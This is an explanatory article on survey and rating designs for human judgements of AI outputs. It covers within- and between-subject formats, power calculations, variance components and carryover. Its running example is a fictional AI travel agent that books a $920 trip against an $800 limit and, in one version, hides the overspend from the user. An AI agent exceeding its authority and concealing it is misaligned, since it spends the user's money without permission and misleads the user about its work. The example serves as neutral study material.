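# Within- and between-subject question formats for human judgements of AI outputs

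## What are the possible formats, and what do they measure?

Human evaluation of AI means asking people to judge what AI systems write or do. Developers use it to compare models, and social scientists use it to learn which AI behaviour the public will tolerate. It is still common, although language models now do a large share of the judging. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found human judgements in 43% of those from 2025, down from 51% earlier in the decade.

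A *rater* is a person who judges AI outputs, whether a crowd worker, an expert or a survey respondent. An *item* is the single output, dialogue or described action that the rater judges. A *condition* is a version of the item or question that the researcher varies. The *question format* determines which conditions each rater sees and which questions each rater answers. Two studies can use the same item and the same question and still measure different things if the raters in one study also see a second version of the item.

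### The overspending travel agent

An AI agent is a program that acts for its user, for example by making bookings and payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a weekend trip for at most $800, and it books one for $920. In the *disclosed version*, the agent then tells the user that the trip went $120 over the limit. In the *undisclosed version*, it sends the itinerary without mentioning the overspending. The versions are otherwise identical. To find out how much telling the user matters, a researcher asks raters "How acceptable was the agent's behaviour?" on a scale from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

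The case is fictional, but researchers ask people about very similar ones. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) read about an assistant that "decides to buy an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for", and chose between "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". People also disagree about disclosure. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tests whether personal assistants keep track of what a user has agreed to. Its human raters matched the answer key in 88% of cases, and most of the mismatches concerned an agent that acts without confirmation and says so.

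### Conditions, questions and items

Descriptions of formats tend to conflate three numbers: how many conditions a rater sees, how many questions they answer about each item, and how many items they judge.

The two best-known labels depend on how many conditions each rater sees. In a *between-subject* format, each rater sees one condition, and the researcher compares different raters. In a *within-subject* format, each rater sees more than one condition, and the researcher compares answers from the same rater. Bielicke, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *PLanet*, a programming language for specifying experiments, apply these labels to individual variables rather than whole studies, which is more careful because a study can contain both. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), each participant saw an AI assistant that either did or did not ask clarifying questions, so that variable was between-subject.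 Every participant also received one correct response and two with a planted mistake, so correctness was within-subject. Researchers call this combination a mixed design.

The *single-decision* format and the *linked sequence* differ in the number of questions the rater answers about each item. In the single-decision format, the rater answers one. In the linked sequence, the rater answers several in order, and later questions build on earlier ones. The number of items has no label of its own, which may be why people forget it.

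*When Robots Say No* (2025) uses different numbers of items (ten), conditions (three) and questions (six). Every participant read ten stories in which a robot receives an unsafe command. Each story ended with one of three robot responses, chosen at random (unsafe compliance, an empathic refusal or a constructive refusal), and the participant then rated the robot on six scales. The paper describes the response as varying between participants, which is true for any single story. But if each draw was independent and gave the three responses equal odds, a participant had roughly a 95% chance of seeing all three across the ten stories.

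Single-decision studies can be between-subject or within-subject. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) used both designs to test whether people choose differently once they hear that an AI has predicted their choice. In one study, 200 people each made one choice and heard that either an AI's prediction or a random wheel had fixed the payoff. This study was between-subject because each person saw only one condition. In another, 303 people each made one choice in each of three scenarios, with a different condition each time: no prediction, a prediction by a human expert, and a prediction by an AI. This study also collected one decision per item, but it was within-subject because each person saw every condition.

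A format can be between-subject even when each rater judges many items. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), raters judged texts drawn from 30 matched pairs, each with one text by a human author and one by a language model. The researchers gave each rater only one labelling scheme (no labels, true labels or swapped labels) so that nobody would notice the manipulation.

A single-decision study of the travel agent could be within- or between-subject. It might use forty short stories about agents that overspend, delete files or send messages, each with a disclosed and an undisclosed version. If researchers randomise the version separately for each story, the study is within-subject, because each rater soon sees both conditions, though never both versions of the same story. If they randomise once per rater, so that each rater sees the same condition throughout, the study is between-subject.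 A third option is to show every rater both versions of every story. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, three computer-science students each gave all 156 scenarios one label apiece for the agent's right response, such as act, ask or refuse. The scenarios included matched pairs, such as one in which the agent either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently, and each student saw both halves of every pair.

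### The same agent in four formats

Here is what a rater would meet in the travel-agent study under four plans.

| Format | What the rater reads | What the rater answers |
|---|---|---|
| One version only | The disclosed or the undisclosed version | "How acceptable was the agent's behaviour?" (1–7) |
| Both versions in turn | One version, then the other on a new page | "How acceptable was the agent's behaviour?" (1–7), once after each version |
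| Both versions side by side | The two versions on one page | "How acceptable was each agent's behaviour?" (1–7 for each), or "Which agent behaved more acceptably?" |
| One version with a linked sequence | The undisclosed version | "Was this acceptable?" (1–7); "Should the agent have asked first?" (yes or no); "Would your answer change if the user had been told?" (yes or no) |

*PANEL* (2026), an open-source platform for human evaluation, includes settings for one-at-a-time rating, side-by-side pairs, between-subject assignment and questions that depend on earlier answers.

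When each rater sees only one version, the result is the difference between two groups' average ratings. For example, if the disclosed version averages 4.6 and the undisclosed version 3.1, the difference is 1.5 points. List (2025) explains in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* that such a number estimates the average effect but doesn't show the effect on any individual. Disclosure might raise every rater's score moderately, or it might raise half the raters' scores by three points and leave the rest unchanged. A recent example of this format is *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), in which some participants considered an AI that holds people to moral standards and others considered an AI that makes the moral decisions itself.

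Showing each rater both versions in turn gives a difference for each rater, which partly helps to tell those two possibilities apart. As List stresses, this format needs extra assumptions. The hardest to meet is usually that the first condition doesn't affect the answer to the next, an effect researchers call *carryover*. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a large version of this format. Each of 248 office workers judged ten scenarios from a pool of 36, some in which they had used AI for a task and some in which they had not, and answered six questions about each.

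Judging an item alone is *separate evaluation*, and judging it beside another is *joint evaluation*. In joint evaluation, raters can either score each item or choose the better one. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators saw pairs of texts together but scored each text separately, from 1 to 5, on five qualities. In a separate study of 30 pairs, raters chose the better text. Scores record how good the rater thinks each item is, so both travel agents can get a 2. A forced choice records only which one the rater picked, even if the rater finds both agents appalling.

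A study can also use both separate and joint evaluation on the same material. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), human buyers sometimes chose between two AI-written descriptions of the same listing, and sometimes picked the listings that interested them from a set in which each listing had one description. After choosing a description, they rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 5 and gave a reason, so the three questions formed a short linked sequence.

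The questions in a linked sequence can be tightly or loosely connected. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), five counselling professionals sorted AI-written email subject lines into good, fair and poor, then ranked the lines within each class, so the sorting determined which lines they compared. A looser sequence can repeat a question. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants had three conversations with an AI assistant about matters of opinion and filled in a questionnaire before and after each one.

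The travel-agent sequence is looser than either, and its questions measure different things. "Was this acceptable?" measures raters' judgement of what the agent did. "Should the agent have asked first?" is about permission, and a rater can sensibly answer yes while finding the outcome tolerable. "Would your answer change if the user had been told?" asks raters to predict their reaction to a version they have not read. A researcher who treats that prediction as a score for the disclosed version is confusing two different quantities. The question also introduces raters to the condition they had not seen, in a study that was between-subject until that point.

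### Chance, order and spread

Two precautions apply across these formats. *Randomisation* assigns raters to conditions or orders by chance, so strict and lenient raters end up in different groups only by luck. *Counterbalancing*, as Bielicke and colleagues define it, puts each condition in each position equally often, so half the raters read the disclosed version first and half read it second.

*VERA* (2026), a study of a dashboard for assessing AI systems, tested every participant in the same order. They first answered questions from raw result files, then answered matched questions with the dashboard. The matched questions named different targets, so participants could not reuse answers, but they could still improve with practice. Any such improvement would make the dashboard seem more helpful than it was.

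We also need three statistical terms. The *standard deviation* is the typical distance of individual scores from their average. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value. For the average score of one group, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, so scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 from 100 raters give a standard error of 0.15. *Correlation* measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It will be high if raters who score one travel agent generously also score the other generously.

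### Consistency, validity and power

"Consistent answers" can mean three things. One is that the same rater gives the same answer over time. For example, a rater who gives the undisclosed version a 3 today gives it a 3 again next month.

Another is coherence between a person's answers. When several questions target the same attitude, researchers often summarise it with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers move together. Chow and colleagues found an alpha of 0.86 for their three questions about seeking a colleague's help, but only 0.63 for three questions about feeling connected to that colleague. Dropping a question about expressing frustration raised the lower figure to 0.75. Alpha suits questions that are meant to overlap, so it would be a poor test for the travel-agent sequence, whose questions differ by design.

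The remaining sense is agreement with other raters. A common measure is kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 86% of items where guessing would give 50%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* reports the same value for human raters who judged whether an agent's action was appropriate. Low agreement may reflect different views about how much freedom an agent should have rather than carelessness. This is one reason to treat labels as an informed reference point and not as the truth, as the *DelegationBench* researchers did.

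*Validity* is whether the answer measures the judgement of interest. Consistent answers can still be invalid. If every rater took "acceptable" to mean "legal", they could agree perfectly every month and still be judging the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues propose a checklist for automatic measures that includes naming the quality each measure is for, a requirement that suits human ratings just as well. With the travel agent, the researcher might want to know how an ordinary user would react to a single overspent trip, or what a considered policy on disclosure should be. A rater who has seen both versions may be better placed to answer the second question than the first.

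*Internal validity* is a narrower idea. By List's definition, a study has it when the observed difference between conditions equals the average causal effect. The travel-agent study would lose it if, for example, some raters of the undisclosed version got annoyed and quit before answering.

*Power* is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a between-subject experiment, needed 158 people to have 80% power for the effect it was testing, and ended with 157. Adding raters makes a study's answer more precise, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen question.

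### How common each design is

Reviews of AI user studies show that the mix of designs differs considerably by field, and no design dominates in all of them. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) covers tools that help people track their emotions, *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers brainstorming with language models, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covers 97 papers on systems that explain their own outputs.

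| Literature | Within-subject | Between-subject | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-tracking tools (*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*) | 35 studies (78%) | 7 studies (16%) | – |
| Brainstorming with language models (*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation*) | 15 papers | 8 papers | 2 papers |
| Explainable AI (Rong and colleagues) | about 30% | just over 55% | about 15% |

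Across human-computer interaction research, within-subject designs are more common than between-subject ones. Bielicke and colleagues searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference, for experimental design terms. Of the 755 papers with such terms, 62% mentioned within-subject designs and 34% mentioned between-subject ones. The search counted mentions only, and a paper can mention both. Experimental economists use between-subject designs more often. List cites a survey of 58 studies, 41 of which were between-subject.

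Rong and colleagues note that within-subject designs are popular where suitable participants are scarce, and mention one study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists. Splitting five radiologists into two groups would leave very few people in each to compare.

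## Which format needs the fewest raters?

The case for showing both versions to each rater applies to five hundred crowd workers as well as to five radiologists. A within-subject format needs half as many raters as a between-subject one if each rater's two answers are unrelated, and about a quarter as many if they are moderately related. But if a study uses only one story about one travel agent, adding raters does not reduce the uncertainty about whether other stories would give the same result.

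### One version or both

N is the total number of raters, and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. The *variance* of an estimate is the square of its standard error. Variances are convenient here because the variance of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances.

In the between-subject format, N/2 raters read the disclosed version and N/2 read the undisclosed one. Each group's average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), or 2σ²/N, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of

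4σ²/N

In the within-subject format, all N raters score both versions, and the researcher subtracts one score from the other for each rater. If ρ is the correlation between a rater's two scores, that difference has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², which is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over N raters gives

2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

Part of the improvement comes from every rater contributing to both averages, which halves the variance. The rest comes from subtracting one of each rater's scores from the other. This cancels whatever the rater brings to both scores, such as a habit of marking everything harshly, and multiplies the remaining variance by (1 − ρ).

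We can calculate the number of raters from the variance once we choose a significance level and a power. We use a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference, in either direction, in 5% of studies where none exists. We also want 80% power, which means detecting a true difference in four studies out of five. The true difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The square of this sum, before rounding, is about 7.85, so for a true difference d the between-subject format needs 7.85 × 4σ²/d² raters and the within-subject format needs 7.85 × 2σ²(1 − ρ)/d².

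Suppose scores for the travel agent have a standard deviation of 1.5, and telling the user about the overspending really raises acceptability by 0.30 points.

| What each rater sees | Correlation between answers | Raters needed | Answers collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | – | 785 | 785 |
| Both versions | 0 | 393 | 786 |
| Both versions | 0.27 | 287 | 574 |
| Both versions | 0.5 | 196 | 392 |
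| Both versions | 0.8 | 79 | 158 |

The last column shows that at a correlation of zero, the researcher recruits half as many people but collects just as many answers. The share of answers saved equals ρ, so a researcher who pays by the answer gains much less than one who struggles to find raters.

The answer therefore depends on ρ, which researchers don't know before the study. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) calculated a close equivalent of ρ for 30 outcomes from published social-science experiments. The median was 0.27, and the middle 80% of values ran from 0.04 to 0.54. A researcher who assumes ρ is 0.5 and recruits 196 raters to get 80% power will have only about 64% power if ρ is 0.27. A small pilot to estimate ρ is a cheap way to avoid this shortfall.

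Under these formulas, the gain disappears only at a correlation of −1, where the raters who most like one version most dislike the other. The formulas assume that raters' second answers vary as much as their first. Liu and Zhang drop that assumption and compare two ways of analysing the same study. The *first-answer estimate* uses only each rater's first answer, which makes it a between-subject estimate. The *pooled estimate* uses all the answers. If a rater's two answers are uncorrelated, pooling stops helping once the second answers have more than three times the variance of the first. For the travel agent, the standard deviation would have to rise from 1.5 to 2.6 on a scale where the largest possible value is about 3. Boredom or confusion might cause such a rise, but it would be unusual. Pooling was more precise in every paper Liu and Zhang reviewed that had a significant pooled effect.

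A precise estimate can still be wrong, of course, if there is carryover, which is the next section's subject.

### What happened in real surveys

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six experiments and found that repeated measurement made estimates substantially more precise. Only one experiment was within-subject in the sense used here. Its participants were asked, in random order, whether they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". In Liu and Zhang's reanalysis of the 453 people who answered both questions, the estimate from first answers alone has a standard error of 0.070, and the estimate from both answers pooled has one of 0.033, which is 53% lower. The two answers had a correlation of about 0.5, for which the formula predicts a 50% reduction. A between-subject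 study would have needed about four and a half times as many people to match the precision of the pooled estimate.

The other five experiments used a *pre-post* design, in which each person saw one condition but answered the outcome question both before and after it. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports an estimate by Clifford and colleagues that detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations with 80% power takes around 1,000 people with a single measurement and about 200 to 600 with repeated measurement. The travel-agent effect is also 0.20 standard deviations (0.30 divided by 1.5), so 1,000 is somewhat high compared with the 785 above.

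The range of 200 to 600 is higher than the 196 in the table because a pre-post design saves fewer raters than having everyone judge both versions. Raters still see only one condition, but their earlier answer helps predict the later one. This removes a share ρ² of the variance and leaves 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N. With a correlation of 0.5, the pre-post design needs 589 raters, three times the number in the table.

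Jordan and colleagues found the same ordering in six experiments on three samples of US adults, 13,163 people in all. They used resampling to compare the designs at equal sample sizes. Compared with the between-subject design, standard errors were 51–69% lower in the within-subject experiments and 31–48% lower in the pre-post ones. The within-subject figures imply correlations between 0.52 and 0.80, well above Liu and Zhang's median. Such high correlations are plausible because these experiments changed only a few words of a question. Two versions of one travel-agent story also share nearly all their text, so their correlation may be closer to this range than to 0.27, but this needs testing on ratings of AI behaviour.

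Pre-post designs have a further problem when people judge AI outputs, because nobody can rate a reply before reading it. Diaz and Rossiter (2025), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, had this problem when they replicated an experiment whose outcome was a reaction to the material itself. They asked a related question beforehand instead. Its correlation with the outcome was only 0.28, and the design's standard error was about 15% larger than the ordinary design's. They attributed the larger error mostly to chance, since the comparison involved only about 210 people per design. Even so, a correlation of 0.28 would have removed only 8% of the variance. In the travel-agent example, a similar question would ask raters in advance how they feel about agents exceeding budgets in general, and it would probably do little better.

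### Why more questions are not more items

The calculations so far cover only how much the result might change if other raters judged the same story, the $920 trip. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about overspending agents in general, but they have sampled only one story about them.

A linked sequence makes it easy to overlook how few cases the answers cover. If 200 raters each answer three questions about the trip, the researcher has 600 answers, but they are all about one trip.

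The standard way to handle this is to split the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source of variation. In *generalizability theory*, the branch of psychometrics that developed the method, a fully crossed study of writing tests has seven components. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) lists them: writers, tasks, raters, the three pairwise interactions between them, and the three-way interaction, which also includes the leftover noise. A study of conditions needs a slightly different list.

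| Component | Example | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | One rater scores every agent generously | Comparing each rater's own answers, or adding raters |
| Item | An extra $120 bothers people less than a deleted photo album | Using both versions of every story |
| Rater-by-condition | Disclosure matters more to some raters than to others | Adding raters |
| Item-by-condition | Disclosure matters more for the photo album than for the $120 | Adding items |
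| Residual | A rater hesitates between 3 and 4, or misreads a line | Adding answers of any kind |

Adding raters does not reduce the item-by-condition component. Its standard deviation, τ, is the typical amount by which the effect in one story departs from the average effect across stories. With I stories, this component contributes τ/√I to the standard error. If τ is 0.3, a study of one story has a standard error of at least 0.3. With twenty stories, that minimum falls to 0.3/√20, or 0.067. With the 36 scenarios in Chow and colleagues' study of office workers, it would be 0.05.

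A τ of 0.3 is plausible. If effects are normally distributed with an average of 0.30, it implies that disclosure makes the agent less acceptable in about one story in six. This could happen, for example, when the agent sounds cheerful while disclosing that it has spent the rent money.

Now put raters and items together. If each rater judges both versions of one story, and the researcher spreads the stories evenly over the raters, the variance of the estimated effect is

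τ²/I + 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

For the travel-agent study with ρ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the target of 80% power now requires the following.

| Stories | Uncertainty from stories alone | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | No number is enough |
| 7 | 0.113 | No number is enough |
| 8 | 0.106 | About 10,400 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 912 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 323 |
| 40 | 0.047 | 244 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 213 |

Increasing the number of stories from eight to ten saves more than 9,000 raters, while increasing it from forty to a hundred saves about thirty. These figures are slightly optimistic when there are few stories, because they are calculated as if τ were known, and a real study has to estimate it.

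None of this applies if the researcher cares about one particular item. A company that wants to know how users will react to the exact wording of one notice can ignore τ, and the 196 raters calculated earlier are enough. The problem arises when researchers generalise from a result about one notice to a claim about disclosure.

### Several stories per rater

The choice of format matters more when each rater judges more than one story. Suppose each rater judges twenty stories, and the correlation between a rater's scores on different stories is 0.27.

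In a between-subject study, all twenty of a harsh rater's scores lower the average for the same side of the comparison. The variance of a rater's average is σ²(1 + 19 × 0.27)/20, so the twenty scores carry only as much information as 3.3 scores from separate people. With τ still at 0.3, the study needs about 396 raters.

In a within-subject study, each rater sees ten stories in the disclosed version and ten in the undisclosed version, so differences in how harshly raters score cancel out and about 47 raters are enough. This assumes that disclosure affects all raters equally, which is too optimistic. If its effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, the study needs about 83 raters, which is still about a fifth of the between-subject figure. The format that needs the fewest raters is therefore a single-decision study with many stories and the condition randomised separately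 for each story.

Researchers can estimate the components from a small pilot, then use a *D-study* to project the precision of larger designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes the purpose of a D-study with human raters as choosing how many raters, items and occasions to use with the resources available. A pilot for the travel-agent study would need several stories, since one story gives no information about τ.

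### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the researcher can pay for 1,000 ratings. That could mean 1,000 stories with one rating each, or 50 stories with 20 ratings each.

In theory, one rating per story is the better plan for estimating an average difference, if stories cost nothing to produce. Both plans collect 1,000 ratings, so they have the same residual noise, but using more stories reduces the uncertainty that comes from differences between stories.

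Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion from data on machine translation. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems, on 181 documents, with three raters for every translation. The researchers simulated thousands of smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, then checked whether studies of the same design agreed. Their measure, *stable ranking probability*, is the share of pairs of studies in which every significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in the other.

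With the number of ratings held constant, studies that used one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies that used two ratings per translation on half as many documents. This is partly because individual documents are noisy, and averaging over many of them removes most of the noise. Two raters' rankings of the systems had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 on a single English–Chinese document, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

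Riley and colleagues also strongly recommend giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater, one at a time. This is a within-subject format under another name. It stops a system from gaining an advantage by chance from a lenient rater, or from one who likes its style on that topic.

Later work by Google researchers seems to contradict the advice about ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. They summarise simulations from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The team fitted statistical models to five sets of human labels, including judgements of toxic comments and of chatbot safety, then simulated labels from humans and two imaginary AI models. Model A gave labels from the same distribution as the humans,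 and model B mixed in some noise, so a good evaluation should find that A is better. The team varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and recorded which combinations detected the difference.

For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models worked with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the successful plan with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which used similar simulations on seven datasets, found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could work better than spreading the same number of responses over more items.

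Most of the conflict arises because the studies estimated different things. Riley and colleagues compared averages. Many of the measures in *Forest vs Tree* compare whole distributions of opinion, and one rating per item can't show a distribution. If 11 of 20 raters accept the agent's behaviour in one story and 19 of 20 accept it in another, the majority is the same in both, but a researcher who wants to know how divided people are needs most of those 20 raters. Korn and Welty say that more items usually help to match the majority vote, while more raters per item help to capture the range of views. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites further support for more items, a result by Dorner and Hardt that large budgets can favour labelling new items over relabelling old ones under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

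So a travel-agent study should use many stories with few raters on each to measure the average effect of disclosure, but few stories with many raters on each to find out whether the public is split over silent overspending.

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treat ratings of different items as independent, as if each rater had judged only one item, but real raters usually judge many. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the analysis with real ratings and tracked who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people had judged comments in batches of twenty. Accounting for this overlap raised the number of ratings needed to detect model B's lower accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For some measures that compare whole distributions, the number rose from 500 to 1,000.

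Their results also show that the advice about majority votes doesn't always hold. For measuring accuracy, the successful plan with the fewest total ratings used one rater per comment on the toxicity data and forty per conversation on the chatbot-safety data. A pilot on the researcher's own items is a better guide than either number.

### Longer sessions and drop-out

Showing raters a second version takes time, which raises the cost per rater. Diaz and Rossiter calculate that a five-minute survey of 1,000 people on the recruitment platform Prolific costs about $1,333. One more minute raises that to $1,600, so the original budget would pay for only 833 people.

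In the travel-agent study, the within-subject format would still cost much less after such an increase. If a session with one version takes five minutes and the second version adds one, 785 between-subject raters cost about $1,046, and 287 within-subject raters cost about $459. The saving is large because instructions, consent forms and background questions take up most of a short session, and each rater goes through them only once. With long items, such as full transcripts of an agent's work, reading takes up most of the session, so the cost is roughly proportional to the number of answers. At a correlation of 0.27, the saving then shrinks towards 27%.

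Longer surveys caused little extra dropout when Diaz and Rossiter replicated three political-science experiments, randomly assigning people to an ordinary design or to one with extra questions beforehand. The extra questions lengthened the surveys by 43%, 50% and 110%. In the two experiments that took a single sitting, fewer than 1% of people dropped out under any design. Dropout was much higher in the third, where people had to come back for three surveys over a week or more, but it differed little between the ordinary design (13.0%) and the pre-post design (14.2%).

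They then deleted people at random to see how many the more precise designs could lose and still match the ordinary one. In two of the three experiments, where earlier and later answers correlated at about 0.7, the pre-post design was as precise with half the sample as the ordinary design was with all of it. The same reasoning applies when each rater judges both versions. If a rater's two judgements correlate at 0.27, a within-subject study could lose about 63% of its raters before it became less precise than a between-subject study that started with the same number and lost none.

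That calculation assumes that people leave at random. In Diaz and Rossiter's pre-post designs, the extra questions came before anyone had seen a condition, so they couldn't cause more people to leave one condition than another. A within-subject study is more vulnerable because raters may leave in response to the first version they see. If raters who are angry with the silent agent leave before they reach the honest one, those who answer twice will be more tolerant, and the pooled estimate will reflect their views. A researcher can check for this by comparing drop-out between the two orders. The first-answer estimate can still include the first answers of those who left.

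### Yes-or-no answers

Researchers often replace the seven-point scale with a yes-or-no question about whether the output was acceptable. The answers are easier to report, but they contain less information. If opinions follow a bell curve and the dividing line falls in the middle, a shift of 0.20 standard deviations changes the share of yes answers by only about 8 percentage points. Detecting that shift between subjects takes about 1,230 raters, compared with 785 for the full scale.

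When raters judge both versions, most of their yes-or-no answers cancel out. Someone who accepts both agents contributes nothing to the difference, and neither does someone who rejects both. They may have found one much worse than the other, but the question gave them no way to express it. Only raters who switch show which version people prefer. If a share *a* accepts only the disclosed version and a share *b* accepts only the undisclosed one, the estimated difference is *a* − *b*, and its variance is

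[(a + b) − (a − b)²]/N

Suppose 60% of people accept the agent that tells the user and 50% accept the agent that doesn't. A between-subject study needs 769 raters to detect this difference with 80% power. The number for a within-subject study depends on how many people switch, meaning they accept one agent but not the other. If the two answers are unrelated, half of all raters switch, and the study needs 385. If 20% accept only the agent that tells the user and 10% accept only the one that doesn't, it needs 228. The within-subject study needs fewer raters in both cases, but in the second, about 160 of the 228 will give both agents the same answer, and the direction of the result will depend on the other 68.

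## Does judging one version change the judgement of the next?

Judging one version usually changes the judgement of the next, but in surveys the distortion has tended to be small. In the largest comparison so far, effects were about 20% smaller when people answered twice instead of once. In most travel-agent studies, the precision gained from the second answer would outweigh an error of that size. The error becomes a serious problem when the sample or the effect is large.

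### What a second answer contains

Suppose half the raters read the disclosed version of the travel-agent story first, and the other half read the undisclosed version first. Liu and Zhang model this with *potential outcomes*, the answers a rater would give under each order. A researcher sees each rater's answers under only one order and has to infer the answers under the other order from other raters.

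The model builds each answer from up to three parts:

answer = π + dτ + carryover

The baseline, π, is the score the rater would give the undisclosed version at that point in the study. The effect, τ, is what disclosure adds to that score. It applies only when the current version is the disclosed one (d = 1, otherwise d = 0). Carryover affects only second answers, because nothing comes before the first. Its average is δ₀ for raters who began with the undisclosed version and δ₁ for those who began with the disclosed one. All three parts can vary from rater to rater, so the table shows averages.

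| Order | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, then undisclosed | π₁ + τ | π₂ + δ₁ |
| Undisclosed, then disclosed | π₁ | π₂ + τ + δ₀ |

Among first answers, the disclosed version beats the undisclosed one by exactly τ. Among second answers, it does so by τ + δ₀ − δ₁. The *carryover gap*, δ, is δ₀ − δ₁, the difference in average carryover between the two orders. The pooled estimate is the average of the two comparisons, so it equals

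τ + δ/2

Carryover of any size leaves this estimate unbiased if it is the same in both orders. Here are four things that could happen in the travel-agent study if the true effect of disclosure is 0.30 points.

| What the first version does to raters | δ₀ | δ₁ | Gap (δ) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either version makes them warier of agents | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The difference between the versions strikes them | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 | 0.50 |
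| They keep their second score close to their first | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| The undisclosed version alone makes them distrustful | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

In the first row, raters lower their second score by half a point, and the estimate is still right. In the last row, the carryover is smaller, but the estimate misses two thirds of the effect because the carryover occurs after only one of the versions. Counterbalancing doesn't correct this because it can't make the carryover from the two versions equal.

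Even when the gap is zero, the usual paired comparison can be biased if more raters get one order than the other, because a general rise or fall between first and second answers no longer cancels out. Liu and Zhang recommend estimating the effect separately for first and second answers and averaging the two estimates with equal weight, which works for groups of any size.

### Why a test for carryover doesn't help

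Liu and Zhang show that testing for the gap before deciding which answers to use gives misleading results. In this two-step procedure, the researcher first estimates the gap by subtracting the first-answer difference from the second-answer difference. If the estimate doesn't differ significantly from zero, the researcher pools the first and second answers. If it does, the researcher uses only the first answers.

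Part of the trouble is that the test is weak. With equal groups and equally variable answers, the estimated gap has a variance of

8σ²(1 + ρ)/N

which is 2(1 + ρ) times the variance of the first-answer estimate. A high correlation between a rater's two answers makes pooling precise, but it makes this test worse. A rater's harshness cancels in the pooled estimate, but the gap depends on the sum of the two scores, so there the harshness counts twice.

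At a correlation of 0.5, 196 raters were enough for the within-subject travel-agent study. With that many raters, the test for carryover would detect a gap of 0.60 points only about 37% of the time, even though a gap that large would double the estimated effect. Detecting the gap of −0.12 in the table with 80% power would take about 14,700 raters. With 785, the researcher could have measured the effect of disclosure from first answers alone, without pooling them with second answers.

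Liu and Zhang prove that the carryover test has less power than the first-answer test of the effect whenever a rater's answers aren't negatively correlated and the gap is no larger than the effect. They illustrate this with the experiment by Clifford and colleagues about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", which had 453 people and a three-point scale. The smallest effect detectable from first answers with 80% power was 0.20 points, while the smallest detectable gap was 0.34. When Liu and Zhang created a gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers in one order, the carryover test did not detect it.

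The procedure also makes the confidence interval less reliable. A 95% interval should contain the true effect in 95% of studies, a share called its *coverage*. In simulations based on the same experiment, coverage was 92.4% with no gap and as low as 43.3% with a gap of 0.19 points.

The shortfall at zero gap, where pooling is correct, comes from the 5% of studies in which the test raises a false alarm. These are the studies where first and second answers happen to disagree most. The researcher then discards the second answers and keeps first answers that are unusually far from the true value. When there is a real gap, the more common mistake is to miss it and report a narrow interval around the wrong number.

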